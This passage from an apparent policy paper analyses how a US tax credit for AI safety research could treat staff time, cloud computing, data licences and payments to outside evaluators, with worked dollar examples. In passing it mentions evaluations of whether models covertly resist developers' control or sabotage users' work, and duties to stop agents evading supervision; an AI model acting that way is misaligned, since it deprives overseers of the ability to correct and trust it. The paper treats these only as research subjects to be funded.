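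Experiment logs can help check whether the time records are plausible. Before each experiment, the team would write down the question, the part of the project it belonged to and the listed safety problem it addressed, if any. If staff recorded 60% of their time as safety work but only 20% of the experiments addressed a safety problem, the developer would have to explain the difference. A good explanation might be that the safety experiments took longer to set up.

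Computing records could carry the same experiment numbers as the log, so that an inspector could match the two. But computer time is a poor guide to staff costs, because one large training run can use more of it than hundreds of small safety experiments.

These records may produce different shares for the same project. Because the existing regulation allows a company to measure activity by cost or on any other reasonable basis that it applies consistently, a developer could choose the record that gives the highest share. The safety credit should therefore require companies to divide wages according to time spent and use the other records only as checks.

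The base-year figures in *George* were estimates. The consultants found that research made up an average of 10.23% of supply costs in the years of the claim and applied that percentage to three earlier years. No records supported this, so the court rejected the figures and used a lower credit rate of 6%. An AI developer should likewise not expect to apply a 60% share calculated this year to last year's accounts.

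The developer also has to use the same method every year. If it counted $6 million for a project last year using the incremental method, and $18 million for an identical project this year using the proportional method, a 25% credit on the apparent $12 million increase would pay it $3 million.

### Who sets the share

The developer has to propose the safety share, since nobody else knows what its engineers did, but the law can control when it does so. Under the two-function software rule, a company estimates at the start of development how much outsiders will use the software, by an objective method such as processing time or the amount of data transferred. This prevents it from choosing a convenient figure afterwards, but a research project may change direction within weeks. Time records reflect what happened, although the people filling them in may know which codes earn the credit.

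Congress could require the developer to file an expected qualifying share before the project began and claim the share in its records at the end, with a written explanation if the two differed by more than ten percentage points. If the developer expected 60% and recorded 75%, the difference would add $4.5 million to its qualifying expenditure and $1.1 million to its credit.

The IRS would review the figure and could replace it, but its capacity to do so has shrunk. Roberson and colleagues, who advise companies on research credit disputes, report that the agency lost about 27% of its workforce in 2025. They also cite a news report that it cut 120 of roughly 260 engineering jobs in the division that examines large businesses. More junior engineers now lead examinations, often with little experience of the industry. They could check whether a time code matches an experiment log but would struggle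 to judge whether a week of training was 40% or 60% safety work, which is another reason to have a fixed share for joint work.

Data analysis could help select claims for review. Roberson and colleagues expect the IRS to use it to flag unusual research credits, such as a credit that rises suddenly with no change in staff. If companies had to report the safety share of each project, a cluster of projects just above 80% would be easy to find.

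### Choosing a method for each kind of project

No single method suits every project. For a commercial product with added safeguards, the incremental rule is best because the company would have built the product anyway and customers already pay for some of its safety. The developer should have to prove the cost of the commercial version. Without that proof, it should get no credit for the project, not even for a separable part. Otherwise the developer in the example would get a larger credit by discarding the record of its $24 million budget and claiming the $9 million detector.

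One objection to the incremental rule is that it favours careless companies. A rival that would otherwise have released its model with no safeguards might have spent $12 million on the commercial version. It could then claim $18 million for the same $30 million project, three times as much as the more careful developer. The Treasury could reduce this advantage by publishing a list of standard industry safeguards and treating them as part of every commercial version.

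A proportional split is better for research with no realistic commercial version. For example, a team might study why training makes models overconfident, hoping both to prevent deception and to improve accuracy. Nobody would have budgeted for half of that study, so any estimate of what half would have cost would be invented. Time records at least describe work that took place. If the records for the whole study were unreliable, the company could shrink its claim back to any part that had good records of its own.

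The 80% rule is useful for small projects, where dividing the cost may take more effort than the credit is worth. With a limit of $1 million per project, it could count at most $200,000 of other work as safety research, which would cost the government $50,000. The law would need to treat closely related projects as one, so that companies could not split a large project to get under the limit.

The two-function rule is best kept for software. A monitoring system might detect dangerous requests and collect data on how customers use the product. The developer could measure each function's share of the processing time, but it cannot measure how an engineer's thinking is split between two purposes. The 25% allowance would apply only to the shared part, and only if safety accounted for at least a quarter of that part's use.

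The example developer's training project produces a commercial model, so the incremental rule applies. If the developer can document the $24 million budget, $6 million qualifies and the credit is $1.5 million. If it could label the whole project as safety research, the credit would be $7.5 million.

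## Counting computing, cloud and data costs

The example developer spends $25 million on computing and data. Section 41 counts researchers' wages with few limits but excludes the cost of many of the machines they use, even when the experiments qualify.

### Why owned machines do not count

Besides wages and contract research, section 41 allows two kinds of cost that might cover machines and data: supplies, and payments for the right to use computers.

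The statute defines "supplies" as tangible property other than land and anything a company can depreciate, meaning deduct as it wears out or loses value. A server lasts for years, so neither its price nor its yearly depreciation counts. A data licence does not count because it is not tangible. Electricity is normally excluded as an overhead, but the regulation makes an exception for research that needs extraordinary amounts of it, such as laser or nuclear research. A developer with its own machines could try to claim the power for a large experiment on that basis.

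The tax code supports company-owned computers in another way. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Recommendations for Items to be Included on the 2026–2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026) refers to the permanent 100% first-year depreciation deduction for qualified property acquired after January 19, 2025. A profitable developer that buys $3 million of servers for safety work can therefore save $630,000 in federal tax that year. It would save the same amount if it used the servers for advertising, so the deduction gives it no reason to prefer safety work.

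### The 1989 rule on rented computers

The original 1981 credit covered rent on any personal property used in research. Congress narrowed this to computers in 1986, according to The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*. Computers were then large and expensive, and Congress wanted to help small businesses that could not afford their own. In 1989 the Treasury added three conditions:

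1. Someone other than the taxpayer owns and operates the computer.
2. The computer is off the taxpayer's premises.
3. The taxpayer is not its primary user.

Without these conditions, a developer could sell its servers to a leasing company, rent them back and claim the rent. The statute also disallows rent to the extent that the claimant receives rent for substantially identical property, so two companies cannot create claims by renting each other similar machines.

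The Treasury has never revised the conditions. The statute doesn't mention a computer's location or its main user, but it expressly leaves the details to Treasury regulations. That makes the conditions harder to challenge in court than an ordinary agency interpretation, even after *Loper Bright*. A company that wants different conditions will probably need the Treasury or Congress to change them.

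### Why reserved capacity is doubtful

A developer that rents cloud machines by the hour has a good claim to the credit because the provider owns the machines and runs them in its own building, and other customers use them the rest of the time. But the developer is a chip's only user during the hour it rents, so the claim depends on the inspector looking at a longer period.

Reserved capacity is harder to classify. At $3 per chip per hour, $9 million reserves about 340 AI chips for a year. If each chip is a "computer", the developer is the only user, so it gets no credit. If the computer is a data centre with 10,000 chips, the developer uses 3.4% of it and could receive $2.25 million at a 25% rate.

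The regulation leaves unclear which reading is right. As The Tax Adviser points out, it defines neither "computer" nor "primary", and the June 2025 edition of the IRS audit guide only repeats the statute. It would be reasonable to read "primary" as more than half of the use, but a cloud customer may not know which servers ran its work or who else used them. Under the first condition, an inspector could also argue that the developer operates the reserved machines if its own engineers manage them and install the software.

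The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) concerns a different tax but suggests one way to measure use. It would apply special rules to a data centre if a single customer used more than half of the services the centre supplied and spent at least $2 billion a year on such services. The staff had in mind contracts that reserve an entire data centre for years, sometimes before it is built. If use is measured by the building in this way, the example developer's 340 chips would not make it a primary user, while a laboratory that reserved the whole site would be one.

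The present rule could also discourage safety researchers from isolating their work. A team studying a model with dangerous abilities has good reason to want machines that no other customer can use, but it could save money by choosing shared machines if those earn a credit and reserved ones may not.

### OpenAI's request to the Treasury

In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernise the rule. Andrew Leahey, who teaches tax law at Drexel University, supported the request in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026). He argues that companies reserve capacity for ordinary reasons of security and performance, and that using a machine exclusively is not the same as owning it. The rule, meant to catch fake outsourcing, therefore penalises companies that genuinely outsource their computing.

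Leahey suggests presuming that a company is buying a service if the provider owns, operates and maintains the equipment, keeps it off the customer's premises and bears the risks of ownership. To limit abuse, the IRS could rebut the presumption. If a provider spent $12 million on chips for the example developer, and the developer promised to cover any loss when the provider resells them, the developer would bear the risk that the chips lose value. The IRS could then treat the developer as the owner. Evidence that the provider sells similar capacity to unrelated customers would help the developer, but would not be decisive.

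The Tax Adviser article, whose contributors work for or with the accounting firm KPMG, also favors a more flexible rule. It cites the Treasury's 2025 regulations on digital and cloud transactions as a model because they look at the substance of a deal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, however, asked the Treasury to withdraw a related proposal on where cloud income arises, calling it rigid and costly. In the same letter, the Chamber sought guidance on how to prove research credit claims but did not mention rented computers.

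One argument against OpenAI comes from the rule's history. Congress kept computer rent in the credit to help small businesses that could not buy a computer. A company able to reserve thousands of chips is not obviously in that position, and it would rent most of them even without the credit.

Critics can also point to an earlier request. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked the government to extend a 35% credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres, server makers and parts of the electricity grid. An opinion column, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism*, objected that the public would be paying for speculative infrastructure that mostly served the company, and argued that any support should be tied to measurable public benefits. The 2026 request is narrower, covering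 only computing for qualified research, but it would also benefit OpenAI.

As of December 2026, the Treasury does not appear to have replied publicly. Congress could write Leahey's presumption into the new safety credit statute without waiting for a reply.

### Britain and Australia

The UK added cloud computing and data licences to its list of research costs for accounting periods starting from April 2023. The cloud category covers storage, hardware, operating systems and software platforms, and has no primary-user test. A company counts the portion it uses for research. The law restricts claims for data that the company may resell or share. Servers that a company buys do not qualify for the credit because they are capital spending, which gets a separate deduction.

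Australia goes further and lets a company count the yearly fall in value of equipment it owns, to the extent that it uses the equipment for research.

If the US copied that rule, it would have to specify which depreciation method to use. Suppose a developer buys $15 million of servers that will last five years. If the cost is spread evenly, it comes to $3 million a year, and a 25% credit pays $750,000 each year. Under first-year depreciation, the developer would receive the full $3.75 million credit at once and could move the servers to commercial work the following January. Spreading the cost evenly would prevent the developer from collecting the full credit before moving the servers.

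### The $25 million line

The table assumes that all the machines and data were used for qualifying safety research. It leaves out computing costs for the mixed training project, which are already included in that project's $30 million.

| Cost | US rule, strict reading | US rule with Leahey's presumption | UK categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud, $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
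| Reserved capacity, $9 million | None | $9 million | $9 million |
| Depreciation on owned machines, $3 million | None | None | None |
| Data licences, $3 million | None | None | $3 million |
| Total | $10 million | $19 million | $22 million |
| Credit at 25%, ignoring the base year | $2.5 million | $4.75 million | $5.5 million |

Australia's treatment of owned machines would add $3 million to the UK total, and bring the credit to the full $6.25 million.

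The exclusion of data licences is easy to avoid. A developer that buys a finished collection of fraudulent messages to test a filter gets no credit, but if it pays its own researchers to collect and label the same messages as part of the experiment, their wages may count. Extending the credit to licences would remove that difference, but the developer could then claim it for data it also uses to improve its commercial model. The law could limit the credit to data that the developer reserves for safety research, and require access records as proof.

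### What the 20% pledge shows about verification

These figures depend on knowing what the machines were doing, which outsiders can rarely check. For example, in July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured to safety work over four years. It disbanded the safety team in May 2024, and Arbel puts the team's actual share at 1% to 2%.

He presents this as a broken promise, and it may well have been, but he does not say what total the lower percentages refer to. The percentage can fall even if a laboratory keeps its promise. If it sets aside 20,000 of its 100,000 chips for safety and later owns a million, the same 20,000 are 2% of the total. "Secured" could include chips that a company has ordered but not received. "Over four years" could mean a fifth of the machines throughout, or a fixed quantity of computing that the company could postpone until the last year.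 Counting chips also gives an old one the same weight as a new one that is several times faster.

A tax credit should cover recorded computing use at a known price, not the share of its computing that a company announces is for safety research. The software that schedules jobs on a cluster can record the chips each job used, its start and finish times, and its project code. An inspector could then multiply the chip-hours by the price on the provider's invoice.

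The qualifying cost also depends on how idle time is counted. Suppose the $9 million buys 3 million chip-hours, of which qualifying experiments use 2 million, other work uses 500,000, and the rest are idle. Counting only the hours used by qualifying experiments gives $6 million. Sharing the idle time in proportion to use gives $7.2 million, which adds $300,000 to the credit. Proportional sharing is fair up to a point, because the hourly price of a shared cloud also covers the provider's idle machines. But if nobody else used the chips all year, a single small experiment would make the entire $9 million qualify. Limiting the idle time that counts, such as to one-fifth of the hours reserved, would prevent this.

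Engineers write the project codes, so a developer could still label a commercial training job as a safety experiment. Tracing what the job produced can help catch this. If the model it trained later went on sale, the job should follow the rules for dividing the cost of mixed projects.

### Shared runs and finished models

Job records are not enough to divide the cost of a single training run among the teams that use its results. Suppose a $2 million run produces a small model for an interpretability team, an evaluation team and a product team. The scheduler records one job, and it is hard to infer why the company trained the model from the number of people who later open it. If the product team would have paid for the run anyway, only the extra cost of serving the safety teams should count. For example, the safety teams might ask for 50 copies of the model saved at different stages of training,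 to see when a behaviour first appears. If saving and storing those copies costs $40,000, the company should count only that amount as safety expenditure.

The same reasoning applies to experiments on a finished model. A study of deception in a developer's most capable model might use $200,000 of computing, but be impossible without a training run that cost $500 million the year before. The developer could argue that the study used up part of that investment, or charge its safety team an internal fee for access to the model. Neither a share of the training cost nor the fee should count, because the developer has already spent the money on training and would have spent it without the study.

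An outside research group that studies a developer's model pays the developer for each use, at a price that may recover some of the training cost. This expense might qualify under the existing rule, because the developer owns and operates the machines and has many other customers. The Tax Adviser argues that a right to use computers includes the software on them, but the Treasury has not confirmed this. The safety credit should state that buying access to a model counts when the buyer and seller are unrelated.

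Safety research still costs a developer money after the model's training cost is sunk, because the chips that run an experiment could be serving customers or training the next model. Arbel expects a credit to influence a research director who is deciding where to send the next cluster of chips, but it can do so only if the cluster's cost qualifies. If Congress copied section 41's categories, the credit would exclude a laboratory's own chips and perhaps those it had reserved, which are the ones a research director allocates. The credit would still lower the cost of hiring safety staff, but they might have to wait for computing time.

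### When AI agents do the research

AI agents can now do some of the work of research engineers, which shifts spending from wages to computing. Suppose a developer reorganises a safety team of ten, costing $3 million a year, into four people costing $1.2 million and agents using $1.8 million of computing, and the research stays the same. The credit remains $750,000 if the agents run on a shared cloud, but falls to $300,000 if they run on owned machines, because only the $1.2 million spent on staff then qualifies.

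A credit should aim to treat wages and computing alike, so that it doesn't reward the developer either for keeping people in jobs that agents can do or for replacing them. Each agent run also leaves a time-stamped record, which is more reliable evidence than an engineer's memory of the week.

A company can inflate its spending on AI agents more easily than its spending on researchers. Hiring a hundred researchers takes months, but a company can start a thousand agents in an afternoon and let them repeat the same experiment. A developer whose agents run on its own model might also claim the $1.8 million it would charge a customer for their work, when the computing cost it $600,000. The credit should cover only the $600,000, and only for experiments that a named researcher planned and reviewed.

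### The risk of a computing subsidy

Companies already try to claim the research credit for data centres. Meta reportedly told the IRS that its AI data centres were "pilot models", meaning trial versions built to resolve uncertainty about a design (Gioino, 2026, *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%*). Meta says the facilities require real experimentation. In October 2026, seven Democratic senators asked the company how much of its credit came from chips, computing equipment and other data-centre materials. All its research credits together totalled $6.6 billion from 2023 to 2025, and nobody outside Meta and the IRS seems to know how much of that came from data centres.

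It may be right about some of them, since a new cooling system or network design can involve genuine uncertainty. But *Meta's Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers*, from the tax policy think tank ITEP, objects that the credit should not pay for whatever equipment a technology company needs to do business. A safety credit could be stretched in the same way, so its statute should specify that running experiments on a machine does not by itself make it a pilot model. Excluding computing altogether would not stop aggressive claims, because companies can make them about wages too. ITEP notes that Meta is also disputing with the IRS whether more than $4 billion of Mark Zuckerberg's pay counts as research wages.

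Congress may move in the opposite direction. The Democratic staff's white paper in the summer of 2026 proposed ending several tax breaks for new data centres, but not the research credit. By October, after the reports about Meta, Senator Ron Wyden's draft bill proposed ending that credit for them too, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The sponsors of a safety credit would have to explain why computing for safety research deserved different treatment.

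The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff expected the biggest cloud companies to spend roughly $700 billion on data centres in 2026. If a credit covered that spending and companies attributed 1% of it to safety, a 25% rate would cost the government $1.75 billion. Where computing capacity is scarce, cloud providers could capture part of the credit by raising prices, and a university that owes no tax would pay the higher price without getting the credit.

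Congress could cap computing as a share of wages. If the cap were half of wages, the team of four people and many agents could claim only $600,000 of its $1.8 million computing bill, and the cap would become more restrictive as agents took over more of the work. A dollar cap would avoid that problem. If Congress allowed only the first $20 million of computing per company, counting companies under common ownership as one, no claimant could receive more than $5 million for computing. But the credit would then not encourage a laboratory that already spent more than $20 million to give its safety team more computing, and the largest laboratories are the ones whose decisions Arbel wants to change.

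A lower rate above the cap would be a reasonable compromise. If that rate were 5%, a laboratory with $1 billion of qualifying computing would receive $54 million, compared with $250 million at the full rate, and would still receive a small credit for each additional experiment.

Excluding owned machines at first is the safer choice. An inspector can check the price on an unrelated provider's invoice, but the hourly cost of an owned chip depends on the developer's assumptions about how long it will last. The exclusion would favour companies that rent over those that build. With Leahey's presumption for reserved capacity and a category for safety-only data, the example developer would have $22 million of qualifying expenditure, including $19 million of computing, which is below the cap. Its credit would be $5.5 million if its job and data records supported the whole amount.

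## Crediting payments to outside evaluators, nonprofits and universities

The example developer pays $6 million a year to outside organisations. A commercial evaluator gets $3 million to devise and run new tests, a university gets $2 million for basic research, and a safety nonprofit gets a $1 million gift. Section 41 treats the three payments differently from one another.

### Contract research percentages

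The current text of section 41, which PolicyRisk reproduces, defines contract research expenses as "65 percent of any amount paid or incurred" when the money goes to an outsider for qualified research. Congress has set higher percentages for two kinds of payment:

| Payment | Share that counts |
|---|---|
| Contract research in general | 65% |
| Research by a qualified research consortium for the claimant and at least one unrelated taxpayer | 75% |
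| Energy research by a small business, a university or a federal laboratory | 100% |

A consortium must be a tax-exempt organisation that exists mainly to conduct scientific research and is not a private foundation. A nonprofit evaluator could therefore qualify its clients for the 75% rate by doing one study for two unrelated developers, but a commercial evaluator could not. For energy research, a small business can have no more than 500 employees, and the company paying it must own less than half of it.

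Only 65% of the contract price counts, as a rough allowance for the contractor's overheads and profit. A developer that did the same work itself could claim its researchers' wages but not their office rent. If wages made up 80% of a $3 million in-house project, the developer would have $2.4 million of qualifying expenditure, compared with $1.95 million for a $3 million contract. Present law therefore gives a developer some reason to keep wage-heavy safety work in-house.

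The location rule applies to contractors too, so a fee for tests that an evaluator runs in London does not count. Paying in advance does not bring the credit forward, because the payment counts when the research takes place. A developer also cannot create a contract expense by paying its own subsidiary, because the law treats companies under common control as one taxpayer.

### Who may claim

Section 41 excludes research "to the extent funded" by someone else. Without that exclusion, a developer could claim the credit on the fee it pays an evaluator, and the evaluator could claim it again on the wages it pays out of that fee. Under Treasury regulations, who may claim depends on who bears the risk of failure and who keeps rights in the results.

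The company that pays for the research can claim the credit if it signed the contract before the work began, must pay even if the research fails, and has a right to the results, which need not be exclusive. The company that does the research can claim the credit if it is paid only if the research succeeds and it keeps substantial rights, such as the right to use the results without paying for them. If it keeps those rights but receives a guaranteed fee, it can claim only for costs above the fee.

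A developer might pay an outside evaluator a guaranteed $3 million for a new test of whether a model sabotages its users' work. The evaluator spends $3.4 million, and both may use the test afterwards. The developer counts 65% of its $3 million, and the evaluator can claim for the $400,000 it spent beyond the payment. If the developer had to pay only when the test caught 90% of planted sabotage attempts, the evaluator would bear the financial risk and the developer would have no claim.

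These rules are mostly compatible with independent evaluation. OpenAI promises in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that no payment depends on an assessment's results, so it bears the cost whatever the evaluator finds. The requirement for rights to the results is harder to reconcile with independence. If an evaluator wrote a report solely for the public and gave the developer no rights in it, neither could claim the credit. But a developer needs only a licence to use the findings, not the power to suppress them, and the statute for a safety credit should make that explicit.

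### Why a gift earns no credit

The $1 million gift does not qualify under the regulations because the nonprofit has not promised to do any particular research or to give the developer any rights. It does not qualify under the separate rules for basic research either, because they require a written agreement.

The developer may still be able to deduct the $1 million gift as a charitable contribution under section 170, which would save it at most $210,000 at the 21% corporate tax rate. It may save nothing, because from 2026 a corporation can deduct only the part of its total gifts that exceeds 1% of its taxable income, up to a ceiling of 10%. A developer with $200 million of taxable income and no other gifts could deduct none of the $1 million, because its floor would be $2 million.

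A developer could turn its gift to a nonprofit into a research contract, but the nonprofit would then be working to the developer's specification. The tax system therefore gives more support to money with conditions attached, even though unconditional money leaves an evaluator freer to choose its questions. Congress has made one exception, for energy research consortia. A company gets a flat 20% credit, with no base amount, for the contributions and fees it pays to one.

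A safety credit that copied this exception would need to exclude organisations connected with the donor. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, has a usable definition. It counts an AI developer's affiliates, such as the OpenAI Foundation, as AI developers if they are under substantially the same control.

### Basic research at universities

Section 41 gives corporations a separate 20% credit for basic research payments, which fund research with no specific commercial objective. The corporation must pay a university or certain other nonprofit organisations in cash under a written agreement. The research does not need a business component, but the usual exclusions for social science and work abroad apply.

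The credit covers only payments above a base amount. For companies that existed in the early 1980s, the base depends partly on what they spent on research then. For younger companies, including most AI developers, it is at least half of the current year's payments. Of the example developer's $2 million, $1 million would therefore earn the 20% credit, worth $200,000. The other $1 million would count as contract research at 65%, adding $650,000 to its ordinary qualifying expenditure.

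Companies use the university and energy credits much less than the main research credit, according to the Congressional Research Service. A safety credit could count university payments in full, as section 41 does for energy research. Generous treatment is easier to justify for these payments than for commercial testing because the research has less immediate value to the sponsor and a university usually owes no tax that a credit could offset.

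### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The rules for contract research are written for cases where a company hires a laboratory and receives its results. But in the most prominent outside evaluations of late 2026, the evaluators work in the developer's offices and report to the public as well as to the company.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company cannot veto their findings. However, it can require them to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

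That power can affect much of a report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and list important evidence it could not discuss.

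OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Their work and terms differ:

| Evaluator | Work | Terms on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly resist their developers' control | OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Claims based on conversations with staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
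| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a planned test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Transluce has editorial control, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

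The terms for Apollo, METR and Goodfire come from announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) adds that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings.

Critics object more to the evaluators' limited access than to the redactions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

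Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. The team soon used that right when its head of research complained in December that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The Nightingale researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

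### Who pays the evaluators

OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and that some declined. Transluce is taking no payment for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI is covering computing costs and providing devices and workspace. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations but accepts free model access and computing credits. Anthropic uses the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

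An evaluator that takes no fees from developers may still receive money from their employees. Transluce allows itself to accept money from developers, including for evaluations, if it discloses this. As of November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations, and it received no money directly from developers in 2025. But unrestricted donations from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up another 6%.

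Transluce charged no fee, so a credit for payments would give nothing for its work. Goodfire's work would fit the contract research rules best, if OpenAI pays for it, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main users of the results. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The standard rules would therefore most easily subsidise the evaluation that is least like an independent check.

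### Whether a higher rate would buy independence

An outside evaluator does not report to the managers who want to release a model, which is a good reason to give outside work at least as much credit as in-house work. The objection is that a larger credit would lead developers to buy more evaluations, which would make evaluators dependent on developers' fees.

This effect is larger when the credit is more generous. Suppose the commercial evaluator has $10 million of revenue, including the $3 million from the example developer. With a 25% credit on 65% of the fee, the contract costs the developer about $2.5 million after tax. If the whole fee counted, the same after-tax spending would buy $3.35 million of work, and the developer's share of the evaluator's revenue would rise from 30% to 32%. With a 50% credit on the whole fee, it would buy about $5 million of work, and the share would rise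 to 42%.

Counting a developer's full payment to an outside evaluator as qualifying expenditure, at the ordinary credit rate, makes the evaluator only slightly more dependent on the developer. The evaluator already has reason to worry about losing a client that supplies 30% of its income, and the developer can decline to renew the contract after a critical report.

Working for free does not remove the problem, because an evaluator also needs to be invited back. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' main conflict-of-interest standard, cannot deal with the pressure created by evaluators' need for future access. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the wider complaint that many of the Forum's members share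 funders and former colleagues with the companies they assess.

A tax law could easily close some gaps in AEF-1. Its checklist asks whether evaluators currently work for the developer, but not whether they recently left it or are discussing a job there. Bak-Coleman points out that one person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and that the answer on the form was still "No". The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

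The standard also requires evaluators to disclose a stake held by a competitor of the developer, but does not clearly forbid such stakes. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. A safety credit could exclude payments to an evaluator in which the developer or a direct competitor holds shares. That would be stricter than the existing common-control rule, which does not apply to minority investments.

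### Pooled funds, assignment and vetoes

A pooled fund would make an evaluator's income depend less on how any one developer reacts to a critical report. If five developers each paid $3 million into a fund and one withdrew over a report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. An evaluator receiving $3 million from the fund might then lose $600,000 instead of the whole amount.

The tax rules could follow the credit for energy research consortia, which requires at least five unrelated payers and lets none of them provide more than half of a consortium's money for energy research. Those limits would not be enough for safety evaluations, because five AI developers could all prefer lenient testing. Most members of the fund's board should therefore have no ties to the companies that pay into it.

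The board or a public agency would also assign the evaluators. A developer could object to a particular person over security or a conflict of interest, as OpenAI can with Transluce's staff, but could not choose a friendlier organisation.

There is good evidence for this approach from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a field experiment in which the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their emissions. Because the experiment made these changes together, it cannot show how much random assignment alone achieved. Chimney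 emissions are also easier to recheck than judgements about why a model behaved as it did.

Assignment would do little good if the developer could then restrict what the evaluator saw. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. The contract should list the agreed access before work begins, and the developer should lose part of the credit if it withholds any of that access.

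The law should also deny the credit where a developer can block a report. METR's terms at Anthropic would pass, but the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025 would not, because assessors needed OpenAI's written approval to publish anything. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is a borderline case. OpenAI cannot stop the report, but the agreement bans results about internal-only models, which include some of the systems outsiders know least about. A reasonable rule would allow redactions for security and trade secrets if the evaluator could say publicly how they affected its conclusions, but would not allow a ban on results about a whole class of models.

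### The $6 million line

A safety credit could set its percentages to reward developers for letting someone else choose their evaluator, rather than simply for paying for outside work. It would count 65% of a fee if the developer chose the evaluator, and 100% if the money went through a qualifying fund that assigned one. Gifts would count only if they went to such a fund, and payments to universities would count in full.

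The table uses a 25% rate, leaves out the base year and treats all the work as qualifying safety research. In the first column of results, the university payment counts as ordinary contract research.

| Payment | Section 41's general percentage | Proposed rule, developer chooses the evaluator | Proposed rule, fee and gift go to the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial evaluator, $3 million | $1.95 million | $1.95 million | $3 million |
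| Gift to a nonprofit, $1 million | None | None | $1 million |
| University, $2 million | $1.3 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Qualifying expenditure | $3.25 million | $3.95 million | $6 million |
| Credit | $812,500 | $987,500 | $1.5 million |

The developer would gain an extra $512,500 by using the fund, but would give up its choice of evaluator and nonprofit. Some developers would refuse, especially if they feared that a fund supported by competitors would send them evaluators those competitors favoured. They could still claim the credit at the lower percentage.

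If $1 million of the evaluator's $3 million fee paid for established tests, which do not count as research, the credit would fall by $162,500 where the developer chose the evaluator and by $250,000 where the fund did.

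## Crediting safety work the law already requires

The example developer spends $4 million a year on safety work that the law requires. It spends $1 million of this on a new method of detecting AI agents that coordinate without permission, and $3 million on established tests and reports. A 25% credit on the whole amount would cost the government $1 million and buy no extra safety if the developer would have obeyed the law anyway.

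A credit limited to increases in spending could still pay for work the law requires. Suppose a new law requires a developer to raise its safety research spending from $20 million to $24 million a year. A 25% credit on the increase would pay the developer $1 million in the first year, even though the law caused the entire increase.

### The fuel-economy example

Under Section 41, a company's reason for doing research does not affect whether the research qualifies. In the eCFR's example, the carmaker redesigned its hood in response to government fuel-economy requirements. The work qualifies because the engineers tested alternatives to resolve a real uncertainty, and the regulation's conclusion does not depend on the requirements.

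The requirements set a target and left the design to the carmaker. If the government had prescribed a particular hood, fitting it would probably have required no experiments. AI laws can take either form. A duty to reduce the risk that agents evade supervision may leave engineers to find a method, but a duty to run a specified test before each release usually leads only to quality control, which does not qualify.

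### Pollution control in Oregon and the EU

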